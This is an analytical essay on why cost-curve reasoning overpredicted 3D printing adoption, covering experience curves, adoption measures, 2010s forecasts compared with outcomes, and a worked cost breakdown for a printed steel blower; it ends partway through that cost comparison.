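# Why falling costs overpredicted the adoption of 3D printing, and what this means for forecasts of AI diffusion

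## 3D printing, cost curves and how adoption is measured

3D printing makes solid objects from a digital model by adding material layer by layer, whereas machining cuts material away from a block, and moulding and casting fill a shaped cavity. Engineers usually call 3D printing additive manufacturing. *Survey on Additive Manufacturing, Cloud 3D Printing and Services* (2017) uses the two terms as synonyms, as is now common, though some writers distinguish between them. The technology dates from the 1980s. In the early 2010s, as printers became much cheaper, many analysts expected it to transform manufacturing within about a decade. The industry has grown, but it still makes only a small share of the world's goods. Forecasts for artificial intelligence (AI) often make the same inference from falling costs to wide use, and the history of 3D printing offers a way to test it.

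### How the machines work

In every 3D printing process, a designer draws a three-dimensional model on a computer, software divides the model into thin horizontal slices, and the printer builds the slices one on top of another. The processes differ in their raw material and in how they make each layer solid.

Most hobby machines melt plastic filament. A motor feeds the filament from a spool into a heated nozzle, which traces the shape of each layer, and the plastic hardens as it cools. Parts that overhang empty space need supports, which the machine prints along with the object and the user snaps off afterwards.

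Resin printers use a liquid that hardens under light. A laser or projector draws one layer, the platform shifts slightly, and fresh resin flows in for the next. This process, called stereolithography, is the oldest on the market. Chuck Hull introduced it through 3D Systems in 1986. It gives fine detail, but the user has to wash the part afterwards and often harden it further.

A third family uses powder. A blade or roller spreads a thin layer, a laser fuses the grains that will form the part, and the machine spreads the next layer. With a polymer such as nylon, the loose powder supports the part during printing. With metal, the laser melts the grains completely, and the heat can warp the part unless supports anchor it to a steel plate, which someone must later cut it from.

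Binder jetting also uses powder but replaces the laser with a print head like an inkjet printer's, which drops liquid glue where the grains should stick. The head covers a layer quickly, but a metal part comes out fragile and needs time in a furnace, where it shrinks as the grains fuse.

These machines don't need a new mould or die for each design, so the first copy of a part costs about as much to print as the hundredth. The drawback is that they print slowly. *Fundamental Scaling Relationships in Additive Manufacturing* (2023) describes manufacturing as a chain of sub-processes limited by the slowest one, which it identifies as often being the operation of the printer's hardware.

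The purpose of a printed object matters as much as how it is printed. A prototype lets a designer check shape and fit even if it is weak or rough. A tool, such as a jig that holds a workpiece in place, helps a factory make something else. A final part goes into a product that a customer uses, and it has to meet the same standard as a moulded or machined part. TechHQ's *3D printing is finding its place in enterprise* lists prototypes, custom factory tools and spare parts as the three main applications in Europe. Statistics Lithuania's *Enterprises using 3D printing* reports that, of the Lithuanian enterprises that used 3D printing in 2019, 68.1% made prototypes or models for internal use and 58.3% made goods for use in their own production, a category that includes tools. Only 38.2% printed goods for sale other than prototypes, and the share was 29.6% among the largest firms, those with 250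 employees or more.

### The experience curve

The argument that 3D printing would spread because it was getting cheaper draws on a long-observed pattern in industrial costs. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. In the 1960s Bruce Henderson, founder of the Boston Consulting Group, extended the idea from labour to the whole cost of a product and named it the experience curve. In *The Experience Curve Reviewed* (1974), he put the typical fall at 20 to 30 percent per doubling, after inflation.

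In symbols, if Q is cumulative production to date and c(Q) is the cost of one unit, then

c(Q) = c₀ (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

where c₀ is the cost at some starting level of production Q₀, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). A value of b = 0.32, for instance, gives a learning rate of about 20%. The formula treats b as constant. In practice it can drift, the subject of *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study of eight energy-related technologies.

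The experience curve's formula does not include time, unlike Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Economists have since generalised Moore's law to say that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year. The percentage varies widely between technologies, and *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvements in performance ranging from 3.1% to 65% a year.

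Moore's law and the experience curve look alike in most data because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, the experience curve makes cost fall at a rate m = bg each year, which is a Moore's-law trend. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this relation on 62 technologies and found that it held closely. The two laws give different predictions when production growth changes pace. Nagy and colleagues point out that if growth in solar panel production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under the experience curve but would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

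### Chips and gas ranges

How quickly a product's cost falls depends heavily on how fast its production grows. *A Skeptic's Guide to 3D Printing*, by the management scholars Tim Laseter and Jeremy Hutchison-Krupat in strategy+business, compares three products using figures it credits to the Santa Fe Institute team behind the 62-technology study. The cost of a transistor on a chip fell 43% with each doubling of cumulative production (its learning rate), and production doubled every 1.2 years. Free-standing gas ranges had a learning rate of 32%, but their cumulative production doubled only once between 1947 and 1967. Polystyrene, a common plastic, had half the gas range's learning rate, but its cumulative production doubled every 3.5 years.

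The number of doublings in 20 years is 20 divided by the doubling time in years. Each doubling multiplies the cost by (1 − learning rate), so the transistor's cost after 20 years is its starting cost times 0.57 to the power 16.7.

| Product | Fall per doubling | Doublings in 20 years | Cost after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 43% | 16.7 | 0.000085 |
| Polystyrene | 16% | 5.7 | 0.37 |
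| Gas range | 32% | 1 | 0.68 |

The transistor ends at a little under a ten-thousandth of its starting cost, and the gas range at about two thirds. Most of that gap comes from the number of doublings. At the gas range's learning rate, the transistor's 16.7 doublings would still cut its cost to about one six-hundredth of the starting level. The gas range's single doubling would cut its cost only to 57%, even at the transistor's learning rate.

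These figures need some checking, because Nagy and colleagues report pooled results and leave the individual products to a data supplement. The transistor figures hold up well. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used mostly the same database with a different statistical method. For transistors they estimated b at 0.849, a learning rate of about 44%, with cumulative production doubling every 1.2 years. At those rates, cost falls over 20 years to about one twenty-thousandth of its starting level, which is half the table's figure but a decline on a similar scale. Their learning rate for polystyrene is about 11%, compared with 16% in the table.

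The figure for the gas range is less certain. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated its trend from 22 yearly figures at about −0.01 a year, which implies a fall of roughly a fifth over two decades instead of a third. They also left gas ranges out of their forecasting tests because the improvement was not statistically significant. Part of the problem may be that prices were used as a stand-in for costs. Henderson lists gas ranges among products whose prices stayed nearly flat for a long time while makers' costs fell, then dropped sharply once competition intensified. None of this changes the contrast with the chip, since a fall of a fifth or a third is tiny compared with a ten-thousandfold one.

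Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat expected the 3D printer to behave more like the gas range, partly because its motors and casing were already mature products with little left to learn. Their comparison also shows that using the experience curve to forecast adoption involves circular reasoning. To forecast cost in a given year, an analyst must first assume how many units the industry will have made by then, which is largely an assumption about adoption. Lafond and colleagues note that a lower price also raises production when demand responds to price. An analyst can therefore assume high sales, derive a steep fall in cost from them, and then cite that fall as a reason to expect high sales.

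### What counts as adoption

"Adoption" can mean several things, and a technology may do well on one measure and badly on another. The adoption rate is the share of firms or people that use the technology at all. Depth of use is the share of an adopter's output or work that is done with the technology. The share of total output is the share of an industry's or economy's whole output, including that of non-adopters, that is made with the technology.

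In a hypothetical region with 100 factories, each factory makes 10,000 parts a year. Sixty of them own a 3D printer, and each of the sixty prints 50 parts a year, mostly prototypes and jigs. The adoption rate is 60%, but the depth of use, meaning the share of an adopter's parts that are printed, is only 0.5%. The region prints 3,000 of its million parts, or 0.3%. When factories are of equal size, this share equals the adoption rate times the depth of use. If printed output doubled every year for three years while total output stayed the same, a market report could cite growth of 700%, but printing would still make only 2.4% of the region's parts.

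Printing's share also depends on whether it is measured by count or by value. If a printed part in the first year were worth ten times as much as an ordinary one, printing's share by value would be about 3%, ten times its share by count.

Surveys of firms mostly measure the adoption rate, the share of firms that use a technology at all. In Ireland, 2.4% of enterprises used 3D printing in 2019 and 1.6% used their own printers, according to DBnomics' *Enterprise use of 3D printing*, a copy of official statistics. A firm that ordered one printed model that year would count the same as a firm that printed parts all day. The Lithuanian survey also records what adopters print, but not how much.

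Over time, the adoption rate of a successful technology usually traces an S: slow at first, then steep, then flat. The standard formula for such a path is the logistic curve,

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, r sets the speed and t₀ is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling. American television followed this shape. Only 9% of households had a set in 1950, 64.5% had one in 1955 and 87.1% in 1960, according to TWICE's *CTA Centennial Part 3*, so the gain in the second five years was less than half the gain in the first. A logistic curve through those three points levels off a little below 90%.

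An observer in 1950 could not have worked out that ceiling from early sales, because the early part of the curve depends very little on K. Suppose two technologies both start at 0.1% adoption with r = 0.4 a year, but one has a ceiling of 5% and the other a ceiling of 80%. After five years they are at 0.66% and 0.73%, a difference too small for any survey to detect. After twenty years they are at 4.9% and 63%. Fast early growth can therefore lead to a very small final market, so the ceiling has to be estimated from other evidence, such as a count of the uses that suit the technology.

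The ceiling also limits how much costs fall. Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat observe that nearly a third of households in the industrial world own several televisions, while few own more than one stove. Once most kitchens have a stove, makers sell mainly replacements, and cumulative production takes longer and longer to double.

### From falling cost to wide adoption

With these terms in hand, it is possible to state what someone has to believe in order to move from "printers are getting cheaper" to "printing will soon make a large share of the world's goods". The experience curve supplies the starting observation. The rest takes five further premises:

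1. The measured cost is the one buyers face. Forecasters can easily track the price of a printer. A manufacturer pays the unit cost, meaning the full cost of one usable part, with material, machine time, labour, finishing, inspection and failed builds included.
2. Nothing else holds buyers back. Either they already have the complementary inputs that printing needs in order to be useful, such as tested materials, trained staff and a suitable workflow, or they can get them cheaply.
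3. Rival methods stand still. The established process for making a part, whether moulding, casting, forging or machining, does not itself become cheaper or faster while printing improves.
4. The suitable market is large. Many of the world's goods are of a kind, and come in quantities, for which printing could be the better choice, so that the ceiling K is high.
5. Adoption follows soon after. Once printing is the better choice for a part, firms switch within years instead of waiting decades for old equipment to wear out and for designers to learn new habits.

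## What was forecast for 3D printing and what happened

Forecasters in the 2010s predicted the 3D printing industry's revenue, the number of printers it would ship, its wider economic benefit, and the factories it would put out of business. Some of the revenue forecasts were too low, but most of the other predictions were too high or too early.

The consultancy Wohlers Associates has the longest series of counts, having measured the industry's worldwide sales of products and services every year since the 1990s. Its *Wohlers Report 2013 Reveals Continued Growth in 3D Printing and Additive Manufacturing* (2013) gives its forecasts from the start of the boom. Gartner (2015), a firm that advises companies on technology, forecast how many printers manufacturers would ship. 3D Printing Journal's *AM market forecasts from 12 years ago* reports a 2013 revenue forecast by the consultancy Lux Research,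 and EDACafe's *Global 3D Printer Market Up +19% in Q4'15* has one by the market-research firm CONTEXT. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, estimated the economic benefit of 3D printing in *Disruptive Technologies* (2013).

| What was forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2020 | CONTEXT, 2016 | $16.2 billion | $12.8 billion |
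| Revenue in 2020 | Wohlers Associates, mid-2010s | $21.2 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Revenue in 2021 | Wohlers Associates, 2013 | $10.8 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Revenue in 2025 | Lux Research, 2013 | $8.4 billion | $16.0 billion or $24.2 billion, depending on the count |
| Printers shipped in 2019 | Gartner, 2015 | 5.6 million | Roughly 1 million (estimate) |
| Economic benefit in 2025 | McKinsey Global Institute, 2013 | $230–550 billion a year | No direct count, but printing's share of goods fell far short |

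### Revenue

In May 2013, after a year in which the industry had sales of $2.2 billion, Wohlers Associates forecast sales of $4 billion in 2015, nearly $6 billion in 2017 and $10.8 billion in 2021. The 2021 figure implies growth of about 19% a year, well below the industry's 25.4% average over the previous 25 years. According to Geiselman's *Additive manufacturing shifts toward production*, Wohlers later put 2021 sales at more than $15.2 billion, about 40% above its forecast. Extending the 25-year average from 2012 would have given a closer estimate of about $17 billion.

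By the middle of the decade, Wohlers Associates had become much more optimistic and expected industry revenue of $21.2 billion in 2020. Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2021 Finds 7.5% Growth in Additive* (2021) reported nearly $12.8 billion. The pandemic explains only part of the miss. Revenue in 2019 was about $11.9 billion, so the industry would have had to grow 78% in one year to reach the forecast. If it had grown 27.4%, its average over the previous ten years, it would have reached about $15.2 billion. By the firm's figures, revenue did not pass $21.2 billion until about 2024.

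Other forecasters were also too optimistic about 2020. CONTEXT's forecast was about a quarter too high. *Additive manufacturing*, by the McKinsey consultants Bromberger and Kelly, cites several analyst reports that expected at least $20 billion. According to Constellation Research, equity analysts' forecasts in 2014 ranged from $7 billion, assuming growth of 18% a year, to $21.3 billion, assuming 34%. The outcome fell inside that range, but the top was three times the bottom, so the range was of little use to an investor or a factory planner.

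Lux Research forecast a 3D printing market of $8.4 billion in 2025. The smaller of the two main counts came to almost twice as much, but most of the gap is probably because Lux defined the market more narrowly. It put the 2012 market at $777 million, about a third of the Wohlers figure for that year. Its growth forecast was almost exactly right: it implied that the market would grow 10.8 times by 2025, and the Wohlers count grew 11 times. Lux was less accurate about consumers. It expected revenue of $894 million from them in 2025, but China's exports of 3D printers, mostly desktop machines, were worth about $1.6 billion that year.

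Definitions can also make a poor forecast look good. In 2013, Wohlers Associates forecast that the industry's revenue would reach $10.8 billion in 2021. *3D Printing Industry Worth $10.6B, Says Annual SmarTech Analysis Data* (2022) reports nearly that amount for 2021, but SmarTech Analysis, a research firm, counts revenue more narrowly than Wohlers Associates does. By Wohlers Associates' own measure, the forecast was well below actual revenue.

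### Printers shipped

In 2014 Gartner forecast that 217,350 3D printers would ship in 2015, close to the 219,168 it later counted. Its longer forecasts were badly wrong. In 2014 it predicted shipments of over 2.3 million for 2018, and in 2015 it predicted more than 5.6 million for 2019, with shipments more than doubling every year. Gartner (2016) then forecast more than 6.7 million for 2020, even though shipments in 2015 were about 10% lower than it had estimated late that year.

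About a million 3D printers were probably sold worldwide in 2019, roughly a fifth of Gartner's forecast, though an exact total is hard to establish. The trade publication 3D Printing Industry put 2017 sales at half a million. According to CONTEXT figures in Channelwise, the Chinese maker Creality shipped over a million printers in 2020, 116% more than the year before, so it must have shipped a little under half a million in 2019.

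World shipments of 3D printers in 2025 were probably close to or above the figure Gartner had forecast for 2019. Chinese makers dominate the market for cheap machines, and Chinese customs data in *Asia AM Watch*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, show exports of 5.03 million printers in 2025, up from about 535,000 in 2017. Gartner had expected shipments to grow about 23 times in the four years after 2015, but growth on that scale took about ten years. *AM Asia Watch* (2026) reports that China exported another 2.46 million printers in the first four months of 2026, 44.7% more than a year earlier.

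3D Printing Journal is harsher, reporting that annual sales passed one million only in 2022 or 2023 and were still well below two million in 2025. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Creality's shipments in 2020, or with Tom's Hardware's *Tariff fears caused a surge in entry-level 3D printer sales*, which cites CONTEXT's count of more than one million entry-level machines in the first quarter of 2025 alone. Gartner's forecast was about six years early, a serious error for anyone who built a business on its dates, but the market it described now exists.

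The number of printers shipped is a poor measure of how many of the world's goods they make. Even if Gartner had been right about 2019, few of the machines would have gone into factories. Gartner expected 97.5% of them to use material extrusion, the melted-plastic process that most hobby machines use, and Information Age's *Global shipments of 3D printers set to double every year until 2019* attributes this largely to sales of low-cost, entry-level models. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) reports that shipments of printers under $2,500 rose 26% in 2025, while shipments of industrial printers, those above $100,000, fell 3%, their fourth yearly decline in a row.

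### McKinsey's estimate

The McKinsey Global Institute estimated the economic benefit of 3D printing, a much broader measure than sales of printers and materials, at $230–550 billion a year by 2025. For each of three uses, it multiplied the size of a market by the share that printing might take and by the gain on that share.

| Use | Market in 2025 | Share using 3D printing | Gain on that share | Product |
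|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | $4 trillion | 5–10% | 60–80% | $120–320 billion |
| Complex parts made in low volumes | $770 billion | 30–50% | 40–55% | $92–212 billion |
| Plastic goods made in printed moulds | $360 billion | 30–50% | 30% | $32–54 billion |

The institute rounded the three results to $100–300 billion, $100–200 billion and $30–50 billion, which add up to its published range.

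Comparing the industry's $24 billion of revenue with McKinsey's $230 billion of benefit does not show that McKinsey was out by a factor of ten. The estimate includes consumer surplus, the benefit that buyers receive beyond what they pay. If printing lets someone make a $20 toy for $8, the $12 saved counts towards the total although no company earns it. McKinsey also said that its figures could not be related to company revenue, market size or GDP, and that it had not adjusted them for risk or probability. They are estimates of what printing could be worth if the assumed shares and savings came about.

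The factors can be tested against spending, because people have to spend money to print things. Consumer goods made up more than half of the top estimate. The $4 trillion was a projection of retail sales in categories such as toys, jewellery and footwear, and 5% of it is $200 billion. Even if printing saved consumers 80% of the retail price, they would have to spend $40 billion a year to make those goods. The entire 3D printing industry took in $24.2 billion in 2025, from factories, hospitals and hobbyists together. Sales of materials for every use came to $4.9 billion, according to UL Prospector's *Latest Wohlers Report Assesses Global AM Trends*. Consumers therefore cannot have printed anywhere near 5% of these goods.

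The assumption about low-volume parts also looks too high when compared with the industry's revenue. The $770 billion included spending on items such as medical implants and tools, as well as on complex parts for vehicles and aircraft. If printing had taken 30% of that market and cut costs by 55%, buyers would still have spent about $104 billion a year on printed parts. 3D Printing Industry's *AM Sector Revenue Reaches $24.2bn as Growth Shifts from Machines to Services* reports that companies that print parts for others earned $11.7 billion in 2025. Many manufacturers print their own parts, and the industry's revenue includes this work only through the machines, materials and software they buy. Adding all of those purchases to the $11.7 billion still gives less than a quarter of the $104 billion.

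The assumed saving of 40–55% also looks doubtful as a general figure. In the Wohlers survey described by 3D Printing Industry, only 39% of end users said they consistently earned a positive return from printing, and another 36% said they did so only on selected projects. Bromberger and Kelly had already observed that metal printing often cost much more than traditional methods, even at low volumes. Printing does save a lot on particular parts, but the estimate depended on large savings across a third or more of a very large market.

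The estimate for moulds is harder to check because the market counts do not separate goods made in printed moulds from other moulded plastic. A factory can print a mould with cooling channels that follow the shape of the part, which lets the plastic cool faster and shortens each cycle. McKinsey assumed that 30–50% of injection-moulded plastic would come from printed moulds and would cost 30% less to produce. CONTEXT mentions strong demand in 2025 for metal printers to make shoe moulds, so some manufacturers do print moulds, but this is far less than a third of all injection moulding.

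Because the method multiplies its factors, an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. If consumers printed 0.5% of the $4 trillion market instead of 5%, the low estimate for consumer goods would fall from $120 billion to $12 billion. The institute had less evidence for this share than for any other factor, because it depended on what millions of people would choose to do with a machine that very few of them owned.

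In 2014 an article in McKinsey Quarterly gave only the top of the range, an impact of "up to $550 billion a year by 2025". Bromberger and Kelly later estimated that the overall economic impact would be $100–250 billion by 2025 if adoption continued at its current rate. Their highest figure is less than half of the institute's. They did not divide their estimate into markets, shares and savings, so it is harder to test than the institute's.

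### The industry in 2025 and 2026

ASTM International (2026), the standards organisation that now runs Wohlers Associates, put the industry's 2025 revenue at $24.2 billion, up 10.9% from 2024. Before the pandemic, annual growth had exceeded 20%. AM Research, formerly SmarTech Analysis, gives a total a third lower but almost the same growth, 10.2%, in *3D Printing Markets Totaled $16.0B in CY 2025* (2026).

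According to *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again*, Wohlers Associates uses a broader definition and works from the top down, while AM Research builds its total from data on individual vendors. Their published breakdowns show roughly where the $8.2 billion gap between their totals arises. Wohlers Associates includes $1.4 billion of software, which AM Research excludes. Wohlers Associates' figures are also $3.2 billion higher for printing services and about $3.6 billion higher for machines and materials together. A third firm, AMPOWER, put the market at €11.3 billion, but it covers only industrial printing in metal and polymer.

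All these totals can count the same money more than once. When a printing company buys a machine and nylon powder, both purchases enter the total. The company then recovers those costs in the price of its parts, which also enters the total. Industry revenue is useful for measuring growth from year to year if its definition stays the same, but it is a poor measure of the value of printed goods.

The 3D printing business has picked up since mid-2025. AM Research's *3D Printing Markets Totaled $4.35B in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that industry revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 13.1% higher than a year earlier. Metal printing grew faster than polymer printing, and revenue from services rose about 17%. Scott Dunham, the firm's executive vice president, attributed the growth to reorganised supply chains and government-backed defence work. CONTEXT figures in All3DP's *The Squeezed Middle* show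 that shipments of industrial printers rose 18% in the same quarter, the third quarterly increase in a row.

Long-range forecasts have become more modest. *3D Printing Markets Stall at $3.52B in Q2 2023* (2023) reports that AM Research expected the industry to reach $46 billion by 2030. AM Research's March 2026 forecast was $57 billion by 2034, which implies growth of about 15% a year. At a steady 15%, revenue would be about $32 billion in 2030 and would not reach $46 billion until 2033.

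The 3D printing industry is very small compared with manufacturing as a whole. World Bank figures put the value added by the world's manufacturers at roughly $16–17 trillion a year, and the industry's revenue of $16.0–24.2 billion equals between 0.1% and 0.15% of that. The comparison is rough. Value added excludes the materials and parts that manufacturers buy, while revenue includes them, so comparing sales with sales would give a smaller percentage. However, the parts that firms print for themselves may be worth more than the machines and materials they bought to make them. For printed goods to equal even 1% of manufacturing value added, they would have to be worth about seven times the higher revenue figure.

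If the 3D printing industry kept growing by about 11% a year and world manufacturing grew by 3% a year, the industry's revenue would take about 26 years to reach 1% of manufacturing value added.

### How much the forecasts relied on falling costs

Few of these forecasters argued that falling costs would lead to wide adoption. Wohlers Associates published its 2013 forecasts beside the industry's past growth rates and expected "strong double-digit growth" to continue. 3D Printing Industry explicitly extrapolated the 42% annual growth in desktop printer sales between 2015 and 2017 to sales of more than 50 million machines a year. Such a calculation requires no assumption about cost, only that whatever drove recent growth will continue to do so.

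Growth rates from a young market are a poor basis for such a calculation. According to Wohlers Associates, sales of personal printers under $5,000 grew by an average of 346% a year from 2008 to 2011, and then by 46.3% in 2012. An analyst who extended the earlier rate by one year would have overestimated 2012 sales by a factor of three.

In its optimistic 2015 forecast, Gartner attributed rising demand from businesses and consumers to rapid improvements in the printers' quality and performance. Low prices affected the forecast indirectly, because Gartner assumed that nearly all the printers would be low-cost models.

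Cost played a larger part in McKinsey's forecasts. The McKinsey Global Institute noted that the price of a home printer had fallen by 90% in four years, and each of its three calculations included a saving over existing products or methods. But its largest mistake was in the share of goods it expected people to print, which depended on more than cheaper printers. Bromberger and Kelly named high production costs as the main barrier to wider use and cited analysts who expected the next generation of machines to cut them dramatically. Their own estimate for 2025 nevertheless assumed that adoption would continue at its existing rate.

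The claim that falling costs led forecasters to overpredict 3D printing is therefore only partly right. Gartner's shipment dates, the mid-decade forecasts of about $20 billion in revenue by 2020, and McKinsey's estimated shares for consumer goods and low-volume parts were too optimistic. But the 2013 Wohlers forecast was too low, and the Lux Research forecast was low in dollars and about right in growth. Falling costs were clearly part of McKinsey's reasoning and of the wider expectation that cheap printers would replace factories. For most of the revenue forecasts, the published reasoning consists largely of growth rates.

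The investment adviser the Motley Fool made the boldest claim about factories in September 2013, when it said 3D printing would "close down 112,000 Chinese factories". Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat wrote their strategy+business article comparing chips and gas ranges partly in response. They are the only forecasters here who applied the experience curve explicitly, and they used it to argue that printing would not replace factory production any time soon. They were right, and China's factories now make more than 90% of the world's entry-level 3D printers.

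They compared the printer with the gas range and argued that its production would double slowly and its cost would fall only gradually. They also argued that, however cheap the printer became, a large factory would still pay much less for raw material than a printer owner would. A hobbyist in 2013 paid $48 for a one-kilogram spool of ABS, a common plastic, while a moulding plant bought resin by the tanker car. Filament cost about 84 cents per cubic inch, which they judged to be far more than a typical factory's cost for a finished plastic product. They expected printing to do well in niches such as spare parts and lightweight aircraft components, and they thought companies would use it to try out designs and then mass-produce the successful ones.

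The first part of the argument has held up poorly for desktop machines. Chinese exports of printers doubled about every two and a half years between 2017 and 2025, faster than polystyrene's pace and much faster than the gas range's. Laseter and Hutchison-Krupat had noted that costs would fall more quickly if sales reached millions of printers a year. Sales did reach that level, but printers did not displace factories. The second part of the argument better explains this, because it concerns the cost of the finished object, which can stay high even when the printer is cheap.

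## The price of a printer and the cost of a finished part

The argument that falling costs lead to wide adoption assumes that forecasters are measuring the cost buyers face. In the early 2010s, most attention went to the price of a basic home printer, which fell from about $30,000 to under $1,000 by 2013. strategy+business mentioned start-ups selling hobby machines for less than $250. But a manufacturer who needed parts good enough to sell was usually shopping for an industrial machine, which still cost about $75,000 on average.

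The more capable machines cost far more than that average. In 2015 the consultancy Deloitte put the largest at almost $1 million and smaller high-end ones at hundreds of thousands of dollars. By then, home printers under $1,000 had been on sale for eight years, but they made grapefruit-sized objects with coarse features, in materials of limited performance.

### Printer and material prices since the boom

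Industrial printers became cheaper, though much more slowly than home printers. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that the average price of an additive manufacturing system fell 51% after inflation between 2001 and 2011, or about 7% a year. The McKinsey Global Institute's figure for home printers is a 90% fall in four years, or 44% a year.

Later evidence on industrial printer prices is mixed. *3D Printing Market is Picking Up, Driving Prices Down*, on 3DPrint.com, reports that 3D Systems cut the price of one industrial polymer printer by 30%, to $270,000. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Entry-level 3D Printer Shipments Surge on Tariff Fears* (2025) reports that average prices for advanced metal printers rose in the first quarter of 2025. Shipments of all industrial printers fell 14% from a year earlier but revenue fell only 6%, so average revenue per printer rose about 9%. Demand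 was strongest for large metal printers with several lasers, so the average could have risen without any model becoming more expensive.

Extra lasers let a printer melt more metal in an hour. GE describes a two-laser machine that could build four parts at once, each 3.5 inches across and 6 inches tall. A manufacturer cares about the cost of each cubic centimetre it prints, which can fall even as the price of the machine rises.

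Cheap printers have also improved. According to Wohlers Associates' *Impact of low-cost 3D printers on the additive manufacturing market*, some machines that cost under $10,000, and often under $1,000, now approach or surpass industrial systems in print quality and part strength. Business buyers seem to have noticed. CONTEXT reports that shipments of melted-plastic printers priced between $2,500 and $20,000 fell 31% in early 2025, as buyers chose high-performance models from the cheapest class instead. The collapse in hobby printer prices has therefore begun to affect some professional users, roughly a decade after the boom.

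Material prices are harder to follow, because they vary with the supplier and the quantity. *Informing Additive Manufacturing technology adoption* (Baumers, Beltrametti and colleagues, 2016) used a price of €88.90 per kilogram for 17-4PH stainless steel powder. *A Comparative Analysis of the Additive Manufacturing Alternatives for Producing Steel Parts* (Sæterbø, Solvang and Pourhejazy, 2025) used 2,362.5 Norwegian kroner, or about €200, per kilogram for the same grade. Two prices are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign of a fall like the one in hobby printer prices. Polymer powder is expensive too. Baumers, Holweg and Rowley, in *The economics of 3D Printing*, paid £45.05 per kilogram for nylon. NIST suggests that wider adoption could lower material prices through economies of scale, particularly if users settle on fewer materials. In that case, much of the saving would come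 only after adoption had grown.

### What one steel part costs

Baumers and colleagues worked out the cost of a real component, a stainless-steel hot-air blower for a food-packaging machine. The usual supplier machined three pieces and welded them together. A printing company made a redesigned version in one piece by melting steel powder with a laser. The researchers got the cost of the machined blower from its supplier and modeled the cost of the printed one.

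They began with the cost of a whole build, meaning everything the printer makes in one run:

C_build = PV + S + (I + E)T

Here P is the price of powder per cubic centimetre, V is the volume printed, and S is the labour of setting up and unloading the machine. I is the hourly indirect cost (the machine, its upkeep and overheads), E is the hourly cost of electricity, and T is the build time in hours.

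One blower then costs

C = (V_b/V) × C_build × (1 − p)^(−n) + Wt

where V_b is the volume of the blower, p the chance that the build fails at any one layer, n the number of layers, W the hourly cost of labour and t the time spent finishing the part. The first fraction gives each part a share of the build's cost in proportion to its volume.

The printing company typically made four blowers in a build and filled the remaining space with other parts. Such a build takes almost 50 hours. Each blower makes up 1.8% of the printed volume, so it accounts for about 54 minutes of machine time. At €23.12 an hour, the indirect cost per blower is €20.77, and electricity adds 16 cents. Setting up the whole build costs €72.04, and each blower's share of that is €1.30.

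A blower and its supports use 8.4 cubic centimetres of steel, or €5.81 worth of powder. After printing, a worker spends 37 minutes finishing the part, including removing the supports, improving the surface, washing and inspecting it. At €22.75 an hour, that labour costs €14.03, more than twice as much as the powder.

Failed builds add another €14.78. The researchers put the chance of failure at 0.025% per layer, and their totals imply a build of about 1,700 layers. The chance of completing them all is about 65%, so the company needs 1.53 attempts, on average, for each good build. This is the least certain part of the calculation. The researchers took the failure rate from a printer that uses plastic powder, because reliable figures were rare. They also charged each failed build as if it had run to the end, although one that fails halfway uses less machine time.

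The total is €56.85. To see how much of that depends on the printer's price, we need to separate depreciation, the yearly share of the purchase price, from the other indirect costs. The machine cost €411,049 and ran 5,000 hours a year, with indirect costs of €17.66 an hour, or €88,300 a year. Maintenance, consumables and the equipment that cuts parts off the steel plate account for €35,887 of that. The remaining €52,413 implies that the purchase price was spread over about 7.8 years, close to the eight years that Baumers and colleagues used in the nylon study.

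Halving the price of the printer then changes the cost of a blower as follows.

| Cost per blower | Printer at €411,049 | Printer at half the price |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of the printer | €9.42 | €4.71 |
| Upkeep, plate cutting and overheads | €11.35 | €11.35 |
| Powder | €5.81 | €5.81 |
| Setting up and unloading | €1.30 | €1.30 |
| Electricity | €0.16 | €0.16 |
| Failed builds | €14.78 | €12.30 |
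| Finishing | €14.03 | €14.03 |
| Total | €56.85 | €49.66 |

Halving the printer's price cuts the blower's unit cost by only 13%. Failed builds cost a little less because the machine time they waste is cheaper, but the costs of powder, maintenance, overheads and labour don't change. If maintenance costs also halved, the blower would still cost about €46. Even a free printer would reduce the original unit cost by only a quarter, about as much as eliminating failed builds.

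Speed has a larger effect, because a faster machine also spreads upkeep and overheads over more parts. If the printer finished the same build in half the time at the same hourly cost, the blower would cost about €41. If the faster machine instead had twice the purchase price but the same upkeep, the blower would cost about €48, slightly less than with a half-price printer at the old speed. Parts can therefore get cheaper even while the prices of multi-laser machines rise.

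Idle time can undo these savings. If the original printer ran for 2,500 hours a year instead of 5,000, depreciation per hour would double and the blower would cost about €71. Baumers and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which Rickenbacher and colleagues used a machine rate of €90 an hour. At that rate, the blower would cost about €156.

### The need for full builds

The machined and welded blower cost €105.00 in batches of 20 and €90.97 in batches of 60. Baumers and colleagues estimated that printing it was 36–46% cheaper, depending on the batch size and the mix of parts in the printer. Their estimate includes the cost of finishing and failed builds.

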